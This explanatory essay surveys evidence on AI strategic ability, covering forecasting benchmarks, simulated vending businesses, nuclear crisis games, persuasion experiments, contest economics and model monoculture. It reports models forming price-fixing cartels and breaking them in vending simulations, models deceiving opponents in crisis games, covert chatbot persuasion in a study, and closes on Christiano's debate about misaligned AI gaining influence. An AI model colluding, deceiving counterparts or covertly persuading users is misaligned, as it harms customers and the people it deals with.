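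Most of that rise came from imitating the larger model's play, which alone took the score to 62.5. Imitating the same amount of its work on ordinary reasoning problems took the score to 60.8, so using games instead added less than two points at that stage. Self-play added 2.4 points. None of the tests involved real-world strategy. Some of the games involve bargaining over resources, but one player's gain is always the other's loss, whereas strategists spend much of their time looking for deals that benefit both sides. *Stratagem* (2026) also found that ordinary self-play training teaches tricks specific to each game, and that skills carried over well to mathematics and programming only after a change to the method.

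Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested more directly how far skills carry over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. They trained copies of the same small model on different questions, with a choice of two kinds of reward. A program could mark the final answer, or a reward model, which imitates human preferences, could score the whole response. Some of their results, alongside a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, were:

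| Training | Competition mathematics | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems, checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| 230,000 questions in many subjects, checked answers | 77.0 | 30.3 |
| 5,000 conversation prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

(The mathematics column gives the percentage of correct answers. The conversation column gives the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a standard one, adjusted for length.)

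Training on checkable problems made the model much better at open-ended replies, so skills do carry over. But the gains levelled off at about half of what the reward model achieved, even with far more checkable data. These were small models giving single replies, which is very different from running a ten-year plan, and larger models may generalise better. The finding still suggests that strategy may be harder to train, because the more effective reward came from human preferences and works only if people can recognise a good answer.

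### When people can't recognise good strategic advice

An AI trained on human judgement may learn to reproduce that judgement, including its mistakes. Having people check more carefully doesn't always help, because reviewing several years of conceptual work can take months or years. Redwood Research proposes training AIs with deliberately weaker checking and measuring how much worse they become on cases where good checking is possible. If weaker checking did little harm, that would be some reason to trust the AIs on questions that nobody can check. Redwood also suggests leaving forecasting out of training and then asking the AI to forecast as well as it can, to test abilities that strategy also needs.

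Gooen points out that human experts also rarely get quick feedback on speculative advice. In the comments, he suggests a way to get feedback sooner. An AI would recommend a strategy, people would agree to have it graded in ten years by the most trusted AI of that time, and forecasting systems would predict the grade now. The future AI would know how events turned out and might reason better than anyone now alive, but it couldn't observe what the rejected strategies would have led to. It would also take ten years to find out whether the forecasts were accurate. A quicker test would be to have today's models grade advice from 2016.

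Track records are a poor guide for buyers choosing an adviser. If one adviser is right 55% of the time and another decides by tossing a coin, then after 20 decisions each, the better adviser has the better record only about 56% of the time, and the coin-tosser is ahead about 32% of the time. The problem gets worse with more advisers. Among 100 coin-tossers, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets 15 or more of the 20 decisions right, while the skilled adviser gets 11 right on average. Once a strategic study costs $20, there could easily be hundreds of sellers with impressive records and no skill.

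If buyers can't tell which advice is good, good advice stays effectively scarce, even if machines produce it cheaply. Sellers would also have little reason to improve their advice, because sounding more confident might win as many customers. Gooen thinks this already happens among humans, where the most popular intellectuals are arguably better at marketing than at research. He cites Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which showed that most expert claims are suspect and that better systems exist, yet few people use them.

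Some people recognise good advice and still ignore it. Gooen attributes major bad decisions more to conflicts of interest and ideological stubbornness than to a lack of intelligence, and says that somebody has often already recommended the right course. He also guesses that a 20% improvement in a company's overall strategy might raise its profits by only 0.5%. A baker who makes $100,000 a year would gain $500, enough to justify a $20 study but far less than the cost of a $20,000 one, while a company that makes $10 billion would gain $50 million.

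The baker can act alone, but a pause in AI development of the kind Dai hopes for would need rival companies and governments to accept the same advice, and each would have to believe that the others had accepted it too. One commenter on Dai's post wrote that many people already have the strategic sense to see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the world to coordinate. The commenter who expected strategic competence to follow general ability argued that shared trust in AI advisers will instead take deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions.

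## How well AI systems perform at strategic tasks

No single test covers all of strategic competence, so researchers have measured parts of it: forecasting, running a small business, handling a crisis and persuading people. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and they are more persuasive than champion debaters in written conversation with strangers. The business and crisis results are harder to interpret because the models mostly played against each other.

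### Forecasting

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A program uses templates to write half of the questions, which concern data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and similar sites, where crowds estimate the probabilities of one-off events.

Several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Its p-value was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in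 the same direction 41% of the time. The p-value was about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. It acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *Not So Fast* that AI systems were being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. The complaint is fair, though the company has a commercial interest in human forecasters doing well in the comparison.

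There is a second difficulty with the market questions. Forecasters on the main leaderboard typically start from a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what someone would score by handing that price back unchanged. The index is

score = 100 × (1 − √(average squared error))

so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. (The error here counts only the probability of "yes", unlike the Brier score in the AlphaBet experiment.) Copying the price scores 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 442 of the 527 entries that Dominus tested did significantly worse than the price. The institute's own baseline models, which lack search tools, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

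Much of the accuracy on these questions therefore comes from the human crowd. A baker who wants to know whether the council will dig up the road outside her shop has no market price to start from. Her disadvantage is probably smaller than the drop to 51.5 suggests, because better systems can search for news, but she shouldn't expect the accuracy that Cassi achieves on a question that thousands of people have traded on.

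Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives bots and its own professional forecasters the same questions in the same season, so the human baseline is current. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, combined their forecasts, and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts.

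| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

(Zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. The spring interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the professionals may still have led then, but by at most about a quarter of their 2025 lead. The best individuals still seem to be ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, although nine had done so in the spring.

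Wilson also combined all 274 summer bots into a team, which scored −12.1, much worse than the team of ten well-chosen bots. Choosing those ten was possible because the bots had track records on a couple of hundred questions that resolved within months.

On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for both people and bots, with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't. A few top human forecasters said in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

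Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. He puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. Until recently, he notes, people had to hire a team of superforecasters instead, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks.

### Forecasting what a decision would change

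Strategists mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether AI systems had passed the average smart person yet, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

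An accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision, because it may not reflect the causal effect of each option. Suppose an AI tells a baker choosing a site that shops on the corner have an 80% chance of surviving and shops by the station have a 50% chance. Both figures could be right and the corner could still be the worse site, if the bakers who can afford the corner are also the ones with enough savings to get through a bad winter.

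Alexander describes approaching a strategic decision by asking for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors, including the decision, make 1,024 combinations. Forecasting all of them would be an enormous amount of work for a person, but with an AI it would only cost more money. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also requires the forecaster to think of the right factors, which more computing doesn't guarantee.

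The institute plans to test causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game and change only the decision being studied. But a game's rules stay the same from one run to the next, and no one yet knows whether a system that can predict how a simulated empire behaves can do the same for a real organization such as a trade union.

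Forecasts of AI progress have been notably bad. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous math problems, during the year. In November, Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. Some experts don't think AI forecasts are unusually bad. If they are, it matters a good deal for strategy, because anyone planning for the next decade has to guess what AI will be able to do.

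### Running a business

Vending-Bench, made by the AI safety company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model runs the business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The headline score is the average of five runs.

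In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 while running a simulated vending machine business, and Gemini 3 Pro reached a little under $5,500, according to Futurism. When several models ran vending machines at the same location, Claude formed a cartel to fix prices.

Andon Labs tried a similar contest with newer models in the summer. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't directly comparable with the $8,000, because competition changes what a machine can earn.

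The models evidently understand some strategy, since proposing a cartel and then cheating on it is what economic theory predicts of a selfish firm that expects no punishment. A real owner who did this could face prosecution, or at least lose the trust of other traders. Some of the models' apparent skill in the simulation may therefore be unusable outside it, and a model that refused to collude might manage a real business better despite scoring worse.

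It is also a small business with a given aim. The model doesn't have to borrow against a house, persuade a landlord to rent to a newcomer or decide whether to sell snacks in the first place. It can easily reverse most of its decisions the next day. Keeping a business in order over thousands of such decisions is a real achievement, and earlier models often couldn't do it, but it is closer to management than to strategy. The scores also rank models only against each other, so they don't show how the models compare with an experienced shopkeeper.

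Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tested AI in a real business. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop with real stock and human customers. It could research suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock, but it lost money in the first phase because it made mistakes and customers talked it into discounts. The second phase went better, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). But a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional AI roles were all introduced together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better strategic ability and how much from the other changes.

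Andon Labs explains in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it runs real vending machines as well as simulated ones because it thinks safety work needs real-world data. Measuring competence needs such data too, because a simulated customer can only exploit weaknesses that the designers allowed for, while office workers who want a free drink will look for new ones.

### Crises and bargaining

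In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action. These could differ, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident that only the side responsible knew about.

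Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. But the order depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. If every game were a coin toss, one model would win all the open-ended games and the other all the deadline games about 3% of the time. This is suggestive, but with only six games it could still be luck. If the difference is real, a single score for "strategy" would hide a lot, because a model that plays well with unlimited time may play badly under a deadline.

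The models often tried to deceive each other, and they reasoned at length about what the opponent believed. Yet no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the violence. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Refusing to concede may be sensible in a game that rewards winning, but in a real crisis both leaders might do better by giving something up.

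A contest between models can't show whether any of them plays well, because every win is another model's loss and the average win rate is 50% however skilled the players are. Payne cites an earlier comparison with humans, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found language models significantly more aggressive than national security professionals in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models were much older than Payne's three, which are themselves no longer at the frontier. Neither experiment could reproduce the fear that one's own city might be destroyed.

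Bargaining leaves more room for both sides to gain. Payne and a colleague had previously run tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. Over almost 32,000 decisions, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly when their opponents didn't, and Claude adapted more flexibly. Such differences could help a user who can choose the right model, but they could also be a weakness, since an opponent who knows which model is negotiating may know how it will behave.

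Diplomacy is a board game in which players make private agreements and then move simultaneously. In 2022, Meta's Cicero system played 40 anonymous online games against people and scored more than twice the human average. That was good evidence that software could win cooperation from humans by talking to them. But a player who breaks a promise in an anonymous game can start the next one with a clean reputation, while a supplier or a foreign minister will remember a broken promise.

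### Persuasion

The best comparison of AI with humans on any strategic skill is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they had been talking to.

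The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help them do well, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare for about eight hours and offered them a chance to win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
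| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

(The shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.)

No individual human reached the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

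The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when claims were false. These results are consistent with an AI that persuades by offering more arguments, rather than by finding the one that matters to a particular listener, as a better strategist might.

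The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

In all these conversations, participants had agreed to talk about the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski (2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

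Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Kalla concludes that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people listen to an argument. The 21-point effect may also fade, and if it faded as much as in the Hackenburg study, about 3 points would remain after ten months.

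Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws a wider lesson from persuasion because it is one of the few open-ended skills where researchers can compare test results with real-world events. He finds no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning the ability into influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. It may be too early to tell, since campaigns have only recently begun to use AI to text voters, and an effect of one or two percentage points would be hard to see in an election result. But if superhuman persuasion were enough to move large numbers of people, someone with money would presumably have shown it by now.

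A strategist usually needs to persuade particular people rather than shift the average opinion of strangers. The baker, for example, needs one landlord, who knows her competitors and has heard sales talk before, to sign a lease. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and so might anyone the listener already trusts. Speaking face to face could also change the result, because nobody can say 294 words in a second.

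### When people take the advice

An AI that is good at strategy might still do little for the people it advises. In a small test of this in the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the elite debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. It showed them how their past conversations had gone and what the AI would have said at any point. They went on to use 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They could imitate the AI's method but couldn't type fast enough to benefit much.

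*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Nicholas Otis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Some were given a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had no average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment gained 15% or more, while those who had been doing badly ended up roughly 8 to 10% worse off.

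The chat records suggested that weaker owners had asked about harder problems, so they may have had worse problems to begin with. They may also have been less able to tell which suggestions suited their business, or had less money to survive a mistake. Newer models that answer hard questions better would help owners with harder problems, but better advice would not help an owner who can't afford to carry it out.

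Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim reached a more favourable result in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024). Using material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, they found that language models could produce and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. However, they measured performance against human opinion. Investors can like a plan that would fail, and nobody started the companies the AI had planned.

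The two results are compatible. GPT-4-era models could write a strategy that experienced people found respectable, but access to such a model didn't raise the average owner's profits. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of what Claude Fable 5.2 would do. The Kenyan experiment is still the better design to copy because it measured profits instead of opinions about a document, though five months is a short time for a strategy to work.

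### Which strategic skills already look cheap

Forecasting is the clearest example of a strategic task that AI systems do well. For questions that will have a definite answer within a few months, a buyer can use AI to get close to the best human accuracy without hiring a team of experts. This should make routine strategic work, such as estimating the price of flour or the chance that a bill will pass, much cheaper.

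Persuasive text has also become very cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. At Fable 5.2's list prices, an AI's side of the same conversation would cost roughly 20 cents. Willing listeners were scarcer, since the researchers paid them about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes, many times the cost of the AI's text.

Day-to-day management may be the next skill to stop being scarce, but the evidence is weaker. AI systems have made money running simulated shops, and the real shop they ran improved, though with a lot of help. For crises, there are too few comparisons between AI systems and people to judge whether human skill will stay scarce.

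There is no good test yet of how well AI systems can make the causal forecasts that decisions depend on, build a coalition among people who know each other and will meet again, or start with little money and standing and acquire more over several years. The last skill is especially hard to measure because developers replace their models every few months, so a model will be long obsolete by the time anyone has a five-year record of its performance. A buyer would have to assume that its successors have the same skill.

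## Competition when every side has the same quality of advice

Competitive advantage would stay scarce even if everyone could buy excellent strategic advice from AI at the same low price, because having an advantage means being ahead of somebody else. Two bakeries could both be advised to take the same corner site, for example, but only one could have it. Access to the strongest models is unequal today, which creates advantages of its own, but the case of equal access still matters because many people expect cheap intelligence to level the competition.

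### A simple contest

The economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in 1980 that works like a raffle, with effort buying the tickets:

A's chance of winning = A's effort / (A's effort + B's effort)

Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for a contract worth 100, and each unit of effort, such as an hour of analysis, costs 1. If B buys 25 units, A's 25th unit raises its expected winnings by slightly more than 1, and a 26th would raise them by slightly less than 1, so A also buys 25. The same reasoning applies to B. Each firm wins half the time and expects to gain 25 after paying for its effort.

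If the price of effort falls to a tenth for both firms, each buys ten times as much. They still spend 25 each and still win half the time. The odds change only when one firm's effort becomes cheaper than the other's:

| Cost of a unit of effort (A, B) | Units bought (A, B) | Money spent by each | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 25, 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.10, 0.10 | 250, 250 | 25 | 50% |
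| 0.50, 1 | 44, 22 | 22 | 67% |
| 0.10, 1 | 83, 8 | 8 | 91% |

A firm's chance of winning is always its rival's unit cost divided by the sum of the two firms' unit costs, so a firm with half its rival's unit cost wins two times in three.

Cheaper effort doesn't help a poor competitor either, as long as it is equally cheap for the rich one. If B can afford to spend only 5, A does best by spending about 17, and B wins 22% of the time. If effort becomes ten times cheaper, both sides get ten times as much effort for the same money, so B still wins 22% of the time.

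B would catch up if extra effort stopped being useful at some point. If nothing beyond 50 units improves a bid, then at a price of 0.10 both firms can afford all 50, and the odds become even. Whether cheap intelligence evens the odds therefore depends on whether a hundredth study would still be useful to the buyer. It would hardly help the baker, but it might help a hedge fund.

Cheap advice can also attract more competitors. When ten equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 9 and has a one in ten chance of winning, so each expects to gain only 1, and together they spend 90. If small bakeries used to rule out a second shop because the study cost $20,000, a $20 study could draw more competitors to every good site.

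### When the contest model fails

In the model, the prize is fixed and effort affects only who gets it, so nearly all the extra thinking is wasted, and both firms would be better off if they agreed to think less. Many real contests also create something. When two drug companies race for one patent, patients get the drug sooner because of the race, and the loser may learn something it can use elsewhere.

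The model also assumes that the rivals can't make a deal. If the two firms shared the contract and spent nothing, each would end up with 50 instead of an expected 25. An AI that could find such deals, or check that both sides kept to them, would make both better off without giving either an advantage over the other. This may be the best reason to hope for large benefits from cheap strategic advice, since wars, lawsuits and price wars all use up resources that the two sides could have divided.

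Some deals harm people outside them. Earlier experiments found that language models told to maximise profit settled on high prices within a few dozen rounds, without communicating, when every seller used the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested markets in which four sellers used a mix of models. The tendency to collude varied widely between models of similar ability. Prices never settled when two sellers used GPT, whatever the other two used. Only markets in which all four sellers used different models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Customers may therefore be better off if sellers don't all take advice from the same model.

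### What firms can gain from advice that everyone can buy

Barney (1986), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, explained why a good strategy may earn a firm nothing extra. A firm has to buy what its strategy requires, such as a site, a patent or a smaller company. If the sellers and rival buyers know what these things are worth, the price rises to about that value, and the firm has paid in advance for all its future gains.

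Suppose two bakers want the same corner site, which would bring in $30,000 a year more than any other, before rent. If both know this, they will bid until almost all of the $30,000 goes to the landlord. If one expects the extra $30,000 but her rival expects only $10,000, she can win the site by paying slightly more than $10,000 in extra rent, and keep nearly $20,000 a year. She profits because her estimate differs from her rival's and is correct, whether through insight or luck.

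Barney concluded that studying the market can't be expected to give some firms more accurate expectations than others, but studying a firm's own skills and assets can. This fits AI advisers well. Any model can count the people who walk past a bakery, but only the baker's own records show that her regulars buy twice as much when they can park.

In 2025 Barney, David Wingate and Barclay Burns applied the argument to AI in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They argue that a lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to the firm and hard to copy, and that AI meets only the first condition. They compare it with personal computers and the internet, which transformed business without putting any one firm ahead. They expect lasting advantages to come from human creativity, because AI "still lags humans in extrapolation". That assessment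 of AI is out of date, but the main argument doesn't depend on it, because if machines are creative too and everyone can rent them, creativity also stops being an advantage.

Some advantages survive even when everyone has the same information. *Strategic factor markets: Bargaining, scarcity, and resource complementarity* points out that an asset can be worth more to one buyer than to another. If the first baker's ovens are next door to the corner site, it may be worth $40,000 to her and $30,000 to her rival. She can outbid him and keep up to $10,000, depending on how well the landlord bargains. Firms also can't buy everything they need. For example, a baker who has paid her suppliers on time for fifteen years has a reputation that her rival can't buy.

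Both exceptions favour firms that already have an advantage. Barney and Reeves argue that AI is more likely to remove a competitive advantage than to confer one, but that it can increase the value of an advantage that rivals can't use AI to copy.

### Whether the models tell everyone the same thing

As an example of the problem, Barney complained that everyone who asks AI for seven new toothbrush ideas gets the same seven, according to the University of Utah's *Don’t look to AI for a competitive advantage*.

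Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models are this alike by asking them 100 open-ended questions. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as the closest possible match. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

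Two answers to the same question will always have something in common, however. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the convergence remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that nobody had measured how similar people's answers were to each other.

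*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity of people's answers with that of models' answers, using 390 prompts in 13 languages that several people had already answered. Answers by different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers by different models and 0.857 for repeated answers by one model. Using several models instead of one would therefore recover roughly half of the variety that a customer loses by relying on one model instead of several people. The 23 models were all open-weight and many were small, so the figures for the best current models could differ.

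For a strategist, it matters more whether models can choose differently from each other when they have a reason to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to do things such as name a city. When the aim was to match an unseen partner, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time and people 31%. When the aim was to differ, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. They gave different answers more often when told to write a long list and pick from it at random. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, but still more often than people.

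Two bakers who both ask for a neighbourhood that nobody else has thought of could easily end up on the same street.

Business advice shows a similar lack of variety. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) made seven models choose between opposing strategies, such as being cheaper than rivals or different from them. Almost all the models preferred being different, thinking long term, and using AI to help workers rather than replace them. In more than 15,000 further trials with ChatGPT, describing the company in detail changed the share of these favoured answers by only 11% on average. Reversing the order of the two options, which has no bearing on which strategy is better, reduced it by 19%.

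The study shows that the models have strong tendencies, but it doesn't show that their advice was wrong, since being different may be the better choice for most firms. It also doesn't compare the models with human consultants, who follow fashions too. Even if a hundred firms all followed the advice to be different, each could do so in its own way.

People may restore some of the variety through how they use the advice. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, where competitors in each contest solve the same data problem. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in details such as variable names. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a starting value for their random numbers used 42. But Burtch found no evidence that the competitors' approaches to the problems had become more alike. He suggests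 that people choose the approach themselves and leave the details to the AI. If he is right, the variety would shrink as people came to trust AI with the approach too.

Similar advice also means shared mistakes. Ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, according to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading decisions. They set aside the part of each decision that responded to a share being underpriced or overpriced, and found that the rest was more alike among more capable models. In simulated markets, AI traders with accurate information brought prices closer to their true value. When all of them read the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with traders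 who bought and sold at random. Each simulation used copies of a single model, which is the worst case.

A firm that ignores the common advice could profit when everyone else makes the same mistake. But the firm would have to know when the advice was wrong, and a model that shares the mistake is unlikely to reveal it.

### Why a perfect strategist can lose a war

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI would help a country at war less than people imagine, because the enemy adapts. His essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the fact that armies learn to be unpredictable. Even the cleverest football goalkeeper will dive the right way only half the time if the penalty taker tosses a coin to choose between left and right.

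Much the same holds in a contest where the side that makes more effort always wins. Suppose each unit of effort costs A half as much as it costs B. B's best plan is to make no effort half the time and otherwise to choose its effort at random, spending at most the full value of the prize. B still wins one contest in four.

Weisiger's example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which depended on hiding where the main attack would come. If the French and British generals had understood sooner and moved their forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. He expects speed to help more than cleverness, but opponents adapt even to fast weapons, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and plain netting against drones. An army that fights with AI-controlled drones would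 need constant replacements, so factory output would limit it. Nuclear weapons set another limit, since a country that could destroy almost all of an enemy's missiles would still have to fear the rest.

The argument is strongest for two well-equipped powers. Weisiger himself expects the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't to grow. Unpredictability protects a side only if it has several options that are about equally good. A penalty taker who can kick only to the left gains nothing by flipping a coin to decide where to aim. A better strategist may be able to take away the enemy's good options before the fighting starts. People are also bad at behaving randomly, so an AI might predict generals who believe they are being unpredictable.

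Weisiger thought cyberwar was the area where AGI was most likely to do much better than people. This possibility has become more pressing now that anyone can download a model that builds working attacks. But he is right that finding more weaknesses does not by itself leave an enemy defenceless, partly because the most important systems are often not connected to the internet.

### Copying a rival's strategy

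In some board games, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, and both players would win, which is impossible. This argument works only if both players have the same options and an extra move never hurts.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to competition between people and AI systems with different goals. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes the assumption that whatever such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people of similar size and resources, with AI help of their own, could do something equivalent and gain about as much. If this holds, people who began with 99% of the world's resources and AI advisers as good as their opponents' would keep about 99% of the influence, so their opponents' superhuman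 strategy would not be a threat by itself.

Christiano offered this as an assumption for the sake of argument and discussed ways it could fail. People may care less than an AI about the distant future and spend their resources sooner, which Christiano thinks would give the AI a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied in the comments that one such advantage might be enough to lose much of the future's potential value. People might also hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because they mistakenly thought it was wise, and Christiano agreed that this failure belonged on the list.

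Dai mainly objected that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and that some strategies may be too subtle for users to understand, let alone copy. Christiano answered that users could give the AI a broad goal, such as gaining influence they could later use however they liked, and leave it to work out which resources mattered. The two never settled whether an AI could do this while remaining under its users' control. The exchange turned into a long dispute over what Christiano meant by a user's "short-term preferences".

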